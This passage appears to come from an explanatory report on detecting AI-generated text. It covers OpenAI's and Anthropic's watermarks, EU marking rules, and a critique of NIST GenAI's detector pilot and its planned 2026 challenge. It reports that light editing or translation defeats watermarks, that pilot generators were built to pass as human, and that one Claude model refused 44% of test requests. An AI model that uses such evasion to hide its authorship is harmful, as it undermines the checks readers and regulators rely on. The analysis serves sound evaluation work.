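OpenAI withdrew its classifier in 2023. By August 2024 it had developed a text watermark but had not released it. In an update to *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024), the company called the method highly accurate but easy to circumvent, for example through translation. It added that even a low false positive rate would produce many wrong flags across a large volume of text.

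Its other worry was that watermarking could stigmatize non-native English speakers' use of AI as a writing tool. This differs from the bias Liang and colleagues found in 2023, when detectors misclassified human writing as AI-generated. A watermark test could correctly detect that a model had processed a text and still do the most harm to people who rely on AI to fix their English.

OpenAI changed course on October 5, 2026, announcing in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* that it would add its textGrain watermark to eligible ChatGPT and Codex text in the European Union over the following weeks. Developers anywhere can turn it on for some models, but it is not the default outside the EU, according to Rijo's *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (2026). The design combines the random green and red lists with a method that leaves the model's word probabilities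 unchanged, according to *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (2026).

Rijo also summarized OpenAI's test results. With a target false positive rate of 1%, the detector caught about 80% of 200-token psychology passages and about 95% of 400-token ones. It did substantially worse on mathematics. Changing a quarter of the words reduced detection to 17%, which suggests the 2024 worry about editing still applies.

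If 100 of 1,000 essays came from a watermarked ChatGPT, and each was as long as the 400-token passages, the detector would flag about 95 of them and 9 of the 900 human essays. About one flag in twelve would be wrong, compared with three out of four for OpenAI's 2023 classifier at the same base rate. But Desai and colleagues also asked general-purpose language models to judge whether texts were AI-written, without looking for a watermark. One of them, Gemini 4 Carbon, missed a smaller share of AI texts and wrongly flagged a smaller share of human ones on English prose than the watermark detector did. The texts were different, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but a watermark no longer has an obvious advantage in accuracy on unedited prose. Its remaining advantage is that the test doesn't depend on the writer's style, so it would still work if models no longer had a recognizable one.

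### The EU's marking duty and access to detectors

OpenAI and Anthropic both acted because of the EU's AI Act. Article 50(2) requires providers of AI systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as artificial, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). The duty took effect on August 2, 2026, for systems that reached the market on or after that date. Older systems had until December 2, 2026, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). Both dates have passed, so the duty now covers old and new systems. Providers need not go back and label text generated before August, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray.

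A voluntary Code of Practice sets out one way to comply. Companies that follow it are presumed to meet the law, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU Commission Publishes AI Transparency Code of Practice* (2026). The code accepts watermarking as one marking technique and commits signatories to providing a way to detect the marks. About 190 organizations had signed by August 2, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft. Anthropic applies its watermark worldwide because it has no lasting way to limit the watermark to Europe.

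So far, few people can check for these marks. Anthropic offers its detector as a private preview to organizations such as regulators, newsrooms, researchers and educational institutions, and OpenAI limits its detector to approved researchers and expert organizations. A university might therefore be able to run a test that a student it accuses cannot. On December 2, the day of the second deadline, Byrne (2026) reported in *Despite the EU AI Act's watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise* that big technology companies were still struggling to let people check texts. Scott Aaronson, a former OpenAI researcher whose 2022 proposal inspired the family of methods that includes SynthID-Text, was "gratified" that the law had passed but "disappointed" that the public had no effective detection tools.

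Outsiders also have trouble confirming that a watermark is there. Desyatirikov (2026), in *Watermark Claims Under Test*, applied a published test that doesn't require the watermark's key to Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic says is watermarked. The test found no watermark in any of ten initial set-ups. In a redesigned version, the model wrote out a long number and then chose one of four fruits. A watermark makes each choice depend on the tokens before it, so the fruit the model chooses most often should change with the number. It did change for Fable, but barely changed for two Claude models that were not watermarked at the time.

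However, Fable refused 44% of the requests and refused some numbers more than others, so the result was inconclusive under the rules fixed in advance. An open model without a watermark also showed a shift of about the same size. The best evidence came later, after Anthropic had added watermarks to the two comparison models. One of them developed a shift like Fable's, with no refusals. That makes a watermark the most likely explanation, but it doesn't show how often Anthropic's detector is wrong. Nemecek and colleagues point out that no company has published how it calibrated its deployed detector. They call for accredited audits and for companies to release matched samples of text with and without the watermark.

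## How NIST GenAI framed and ran its detection tests

Researchers who test detectors usually choose their own texts and tools, so their results are hard to compare. NIST's *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024), an overview of ways to label and detect AI-generated material, notes that many studies report a lack of standard tests and datasets. NIST GenAI is the agency's attempt to provide them. The program is meant to cover text, images, audio, video and code, and it began with a text pilot in April 2024. Some teams entered generators, designed to write text that would pass as human, and others entered detectors, which NIST calls discriminators, to identify that text. After each round, both groups could see their scores and try again.

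NIST wants both AI text generators and detectors to improve. Lee and Iyer (2025), in *NIST GenAI (pilot) Text-to-Text Evaluation Results*, presented good generators as useful for the economy and good detectors as a safeguard against misuse. They described the pilot as a way to learn enough to design a larger study, which could realistically measure whether generators or detectors are ahead.

### How NIST described the dispute

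Iyer, Seo and colleagues published the full results in June 2025 in *2024 NIST GenAI (Pilot Study)*. They call detection a "constant cat-and-mouse game", in which new detectors lead to new ways of evading them and new generators lead to new detectors. They cite neither Sadasivan and colleagues' argument that detectors must eventually fail nor Liang and colleagues' finding on non-native writers. They mark OpenAI's classifier "Discontinued" in their references but don't discuss why. They also list Kirchenbauer and colleagues' watermark among neural classifiers, although its detector only counts green tokens.

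NIST's 2024 overview uses almost the same cat-and-mouse phrase but follows the research much more closely. It cites both missing papers, treats the green-list scheme as a watermark, and classes OpenAI's classifier as a neural detector. NIST said the effectiveness of text detection was a matter of "ongoing debate" and left open how far the impossibility results apply in practice. The overview thanks two of the pilot's authors, George Awad and Yooyoung Lee, and the pilot report cites the overview, so the omissions probably don't come from ignorance.

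The overview also gives advice that can be used to judge the pilot. NIST warns that false positives can be "extremely damaging" and that AUC doesn't capture this well. Some studies therefore report how much AI text a detector catches when its false positive rate is held very low (NIST's example is 0.01%). NIST also advises testing detectors on the kinds of text they will encounter in use.

### The contest

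For each topic in the pilot, a generator received about 25 newswire articles and had to write a summary of up to 250 words for an analyst who needed it to make a decision. Four people had also each written a summary for each of the 45 topics, for a total of 180 human summaries. Detector teams received the human and AI summaries without the articles. They gave each summary a score from 0 to 1, with higher scores for text that seemed more likely to be AI-written.

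NIST had 172 registrations, but only 6 generator teams and 11 detector teams took part, and four teams did both. Six of the detector teams came from industry, four from universities and one from government. NIST identifies the teams only by codes, so readers can't tell whether any well-known commercial detector was included.

In the first round, NIST tested the detectors only on summaries it had made with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. It added the generator teams' summaries in the next two rounds. By the end, in January 2025, NIST had 48 generator submissions and 348 detector submissions. The final test set held 1,503 AI summaries and the 180 human ones.

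### Why a high AUC can mislead

NIST's primary measure for detectors was AUC, which depends only on how a detector ranks the texts. Suppose a detector gives every AI text a score of 0.95 and every human text 0.90. Its AUC is a perfect 1, but a threshold of 0.5 would label every human text as AI-generated.

The Brier score is meant to catch this. It treats a detector's score p as a probability and measures the mean squared gap between p and the truth o, which is 1 for an AI text and 0 for a human one:

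Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

A perfect detector scores 0, and one that always answers 0.5 scores 0.25. NIST reports the two kinds of text separately:

BrierT = average of (1 − p)² over the AI texts

BrierN = average of p² over the human texts

The detector in the example has an excellent BrierT of 0.0025 and a terrible BrierN of 0.81. Some of the real detectors had a milder version of the same problem. These are three of the first-round results against GPT-4:

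| Detector submission | AUC | BrierT (AI texts) | BrierN (human texts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.051 |
| 25 | 0.987 | 0.158 | 0.014 |
| 10 | 0.968 | 0.019 | 0.234 |

Submissions 25 and 10 have similar AUCs but would give an honest writer's work very different scores. A typical score for a human summary, calculated as the square root of BrierN, is about 0.12 for submission 25 and 0.48 for submission 10.

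BrierN also sets an upper limit on the false positive rate at a threshold of 0.5. The rate can't exceed four times BrierN, because every human text that scores 0.5 or more adds at least 0.25 to the sum. For submission 12 the limit is about 20%, or 8 of the 40 human summaries in that round, even though its AUC was perfect.

Even when a detector has a good Brier score, the meaning of its individual scores depends on how many of the texts are AI-written. NIST's standard Brier score weights the AI and human halves equally, as if half of all texts were AI-written. On such a mix, a well-calibrated score of 0.9 means that AI texts get this score nine times as often as human texts do. But if only one essay in ten is AI-written, human essays outnumber AI essays nine to one, so an essay that scores 0.9 has only a 50% chance of being AI-written.

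### The best and worst results

Submission 409, from an industry team coded b3cd9, had the strongest result in the final round, with an AUC of about 0.997 against 26 generator submissions, including NIST's own GPT-4 summaries. (The table that reports this has its two columns of submission numbers swapped, as the lists in the appendix show.) Submission 409's BrierN of 0.0062 means that at most 4 of the 180 human summaries scored 0.5 or more.

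This is good evidence that detection can work on short texts, since the summaries were shorter than Turnitin's recommended minimum of 300 words. The team also entered only once per round, so it had little chance to tune its detector to the test. The detector's AUC against GPT-4 rose from 0.938 in the first round to 0.997 in the last.

At the other extreme, detector submission 474 had an AUC of 0.008 on generator submission 95, from a university team, because it rated almost all of the AI summaries less likely to be AI-written than almost all of the human ones. Reversing its scores would give an AUC of 0.992, so the AI summaries must have differed sharply from the human ones in some way that the detector took as a sign of a human author. Against a different detector, the same summaries produced an AUC of 0.5, which alone would have suggested that nobody could tell them from human ones. Both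 measured AUCs are rough because the submission contained only ten summaries.

Iyer and colleagues list 27 final-round pairings, out of nearly 8,000, in which a detector failed this badly, with an AUC of 0.5 or less and near-certainty that the AI summaries were human. Some of these failures reflect the detector's weakness more than the generator's skill. One of the detectors on the list also failed against NIST's undisguised GPT-4 summaries. Eight of the 27 pairings involve four submissions from one team with identical scores.

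A detector's score could depend almost entirely on which generator submissions the test included. Submission 397 identified every summary from seven generator submissions as AI-generated, and its scores are consistent with only one false positive among the 180 human texts. But it missed every summary from four other generator submissions, two of which came from the same team as those seven.

In the first round, GPT-4 showed no sign of being harder to detect than GPT-3.5, a less capable model, though the evidence is limited. Twelve detector submissions did well against GPT-3.5, and all twelve had a higher AUC against GPT-4. But nine of the twelve came from one team, and the two models' texts didn't cover the same topics. Across all 50 submissions, the difference between the models wasn't statistically significant.

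### Whether detectors improved

Iyer and colleagues conclude that detectors generally got better over the three rounds. Lee and Iyer had earlier expressed this as a win rate, the share of pairings in which the detector beat the generator:

| Round | AI / human summaries | Outside detector teams | Detector submissions | Most from one team | Detector win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 / 40 | 11 | 50 | 14 | 52% |
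| 2 | 430 / 100 | 8 | 137 | 47 | 56% |
| 3 | 1,503 / 180 | 6 | 161 | 92 | 76% |

The rise in the win rate is weak evidence of progress. Iyer and colleagues acknowledge that each round had a different test set, and five of the eleven detector teams had left by the final round. If weaker teams were more likely to leave, the average would rise without any detector improving. One team made 92 of the 161 submissions in the final round, so the pooled figures largely reflect that team's results.

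Repeated attempts are a problem too. Teams ran their detectors on their own computers and got scores back from NIST after each submission. A team with 92 attempts can keep any changes that raise its score, even if they only help on that test set. The test sets also overlapped, and 100 of the 180 human summaries in the last round had appeared in an earlier one.

The definition of a win also leaves out false positives. A detector wins if its AUC is above 0.5 and its BrierT is below 0.25, regardless of its BrierN. The imaginary detector that gives human texts 0.90 and AI texts 0.95 would win every pairing.

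Lee and Iyer added that some detector submissions didn't appear to be "real", including one that gave every text a score of 1, and that NIST would have to remove these before drawing inferences. The June report has the same submission totals as their March presentation, so it seems that NIST didn't remove them.

### What the pilot can tell an accused writer

The pilot's weakest point is its treatment of false positives. On its leaderboard, NIST reported the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 10%, a thousand times the 0.01% it gave as an example in its 2024 overview. A detector with a 10% false positive rate is too unreliable to justify accusing anyone, because if one essay in ten were AI-written, nearly half the essays it flagged would be human-written, even if it caught every AI essay.

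NIST couldn't have measured a false positive rate of 0.01% with this test set. A detector that made no errors on 180 human texts could still have a false positive rate of up to about 1.7%, and with one error the limit rises to about 2.6%. At a rate of 0.01%, a detector would produce an average of one false positive per 10,000 human texts. The 2026 test by Desai and colleagues came much closer to that number, with 9,687 human texts in English.

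The pilot also can't show which writers a detector is likely to flag, because Iyer and colleagues give no results by the writer's first language or any other characteristic. They warn that some detectors may be biased towards certain linguistic patterns and recommend more research on this bias.

The test excluded mixed authorship from the start. In *2024 NIST Generative AI (GenAI)*, the specification for generator teams, Lee, Awad and colleagues (2024) assumed that each AI text was written entirely by AI and set aside cases where people use AI to rephrase or correct their own work. Detectors have the most trouble with these cases.

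NIST acknowledges most of these limitations. Iyer and colleagues listed the restriction to summaries and the strict division between human and AI authors, and said it was uncertain whether the findings generalize beyond the dataset. Lee and Iyer cautioned that the results are only descriptive statistics and are "not automatically generalizable to actual application scenarios". They also wanted more developers of leading models to take part. The two models NIST used for its own summaries are now several generations old, and GPT-3.5 could handle only 27 of the 45 topics because the articles for the rest were too long.

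The abstract of the June report says that AI summaries "increasingly resemble human writing", but the pilot didn't establish this trend, and the detectors' win rate went up.

### The 2026 text challenge

NIST's next test would fix several of the pilot's problems. Under the plan NIST (2026) updated in February, teams will submit their software, and NIST will run it on its own servers using texts the teams never see. NIST will cap the number of submissions and name the teams in its report. Generator teams may also be able to build on commercial models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini through connections NIST provides.

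The challenge adds a third kind of team, which writes prompts for the generators. These teams must produce one set of prompts for accurate texts and another for texts that are misleading but believable. NIST says the misleading texts can help train detectors to recognize such material. Each detector must judge whether a text is AI-written and predict what share of the public would believe the text's main message. NIST calls this prediction a believability score and plans to check it against human readers' judgments.

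The plan also changes what counts as success for a generator. In the pilot, a generator could succeed either by reducing detectors to chance or by making them rank its texts as more human than real human writing. NIST now favors the first and defines success as an AUC near 0.5 and a Brier score near 0.25, because extreme deception isn't the same as writing like a person. Submission 95, with an AUC of 0.008, is an example of extreme deception.

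This definition is better, but an AUC of 0.5 still shows only that the tested detector failed. A Brier score of 0.25 is also ambiguous, because a detector that gives every text a probability of 0 or 1 and is wrong about a quarter of them gets the same score as one that always outputs 0.5.

NIST's documents are not yet consistent. NIST's web page for the challenge, *GenAI*, counts a generator as successful with any AUC of 0.5 or less, even 0.008. The documents also differ on believability. The plan rewards detectors for giving misleading texts low scores, while the web page rewards them for correctly predicting what people believe. The web page's rule makes more sense, since a persuasive falsehood should get a high score if the aim is to predict belief.

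Neither version sets a target for false positives. The plan uses three measures (AUC, the Brier score and believability) and omits the true positive rate at a low false positive rate, which NIST discussed in 2024.

The challenge is well behind schedule. The February plan scheduled a dry run to end in June 2026 and two test phases to run between late July and the end of October. By June, NIST had moved the dry run to September and October and left the dates of both phases undecided. In October, the program's home page listed the text challenge as ongoing and due to launch that month, but NIST still described dry-run submissions as "available soon".

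The home page also uses the term "super intelligence" where NIST's earlier reports use "AI." According to Dickey's *AI by any other name?*, an executive order of September 29, 2026, directed federal agencies to make that substitution.

A separate challenge on embedding and detecting image watermarks was also due to launch in October, but NIST hadn't yet published its evaluation plan. The home page lists no equivalent challenge for text, so nothing announced there would test the watermarks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now put in their models' writing.
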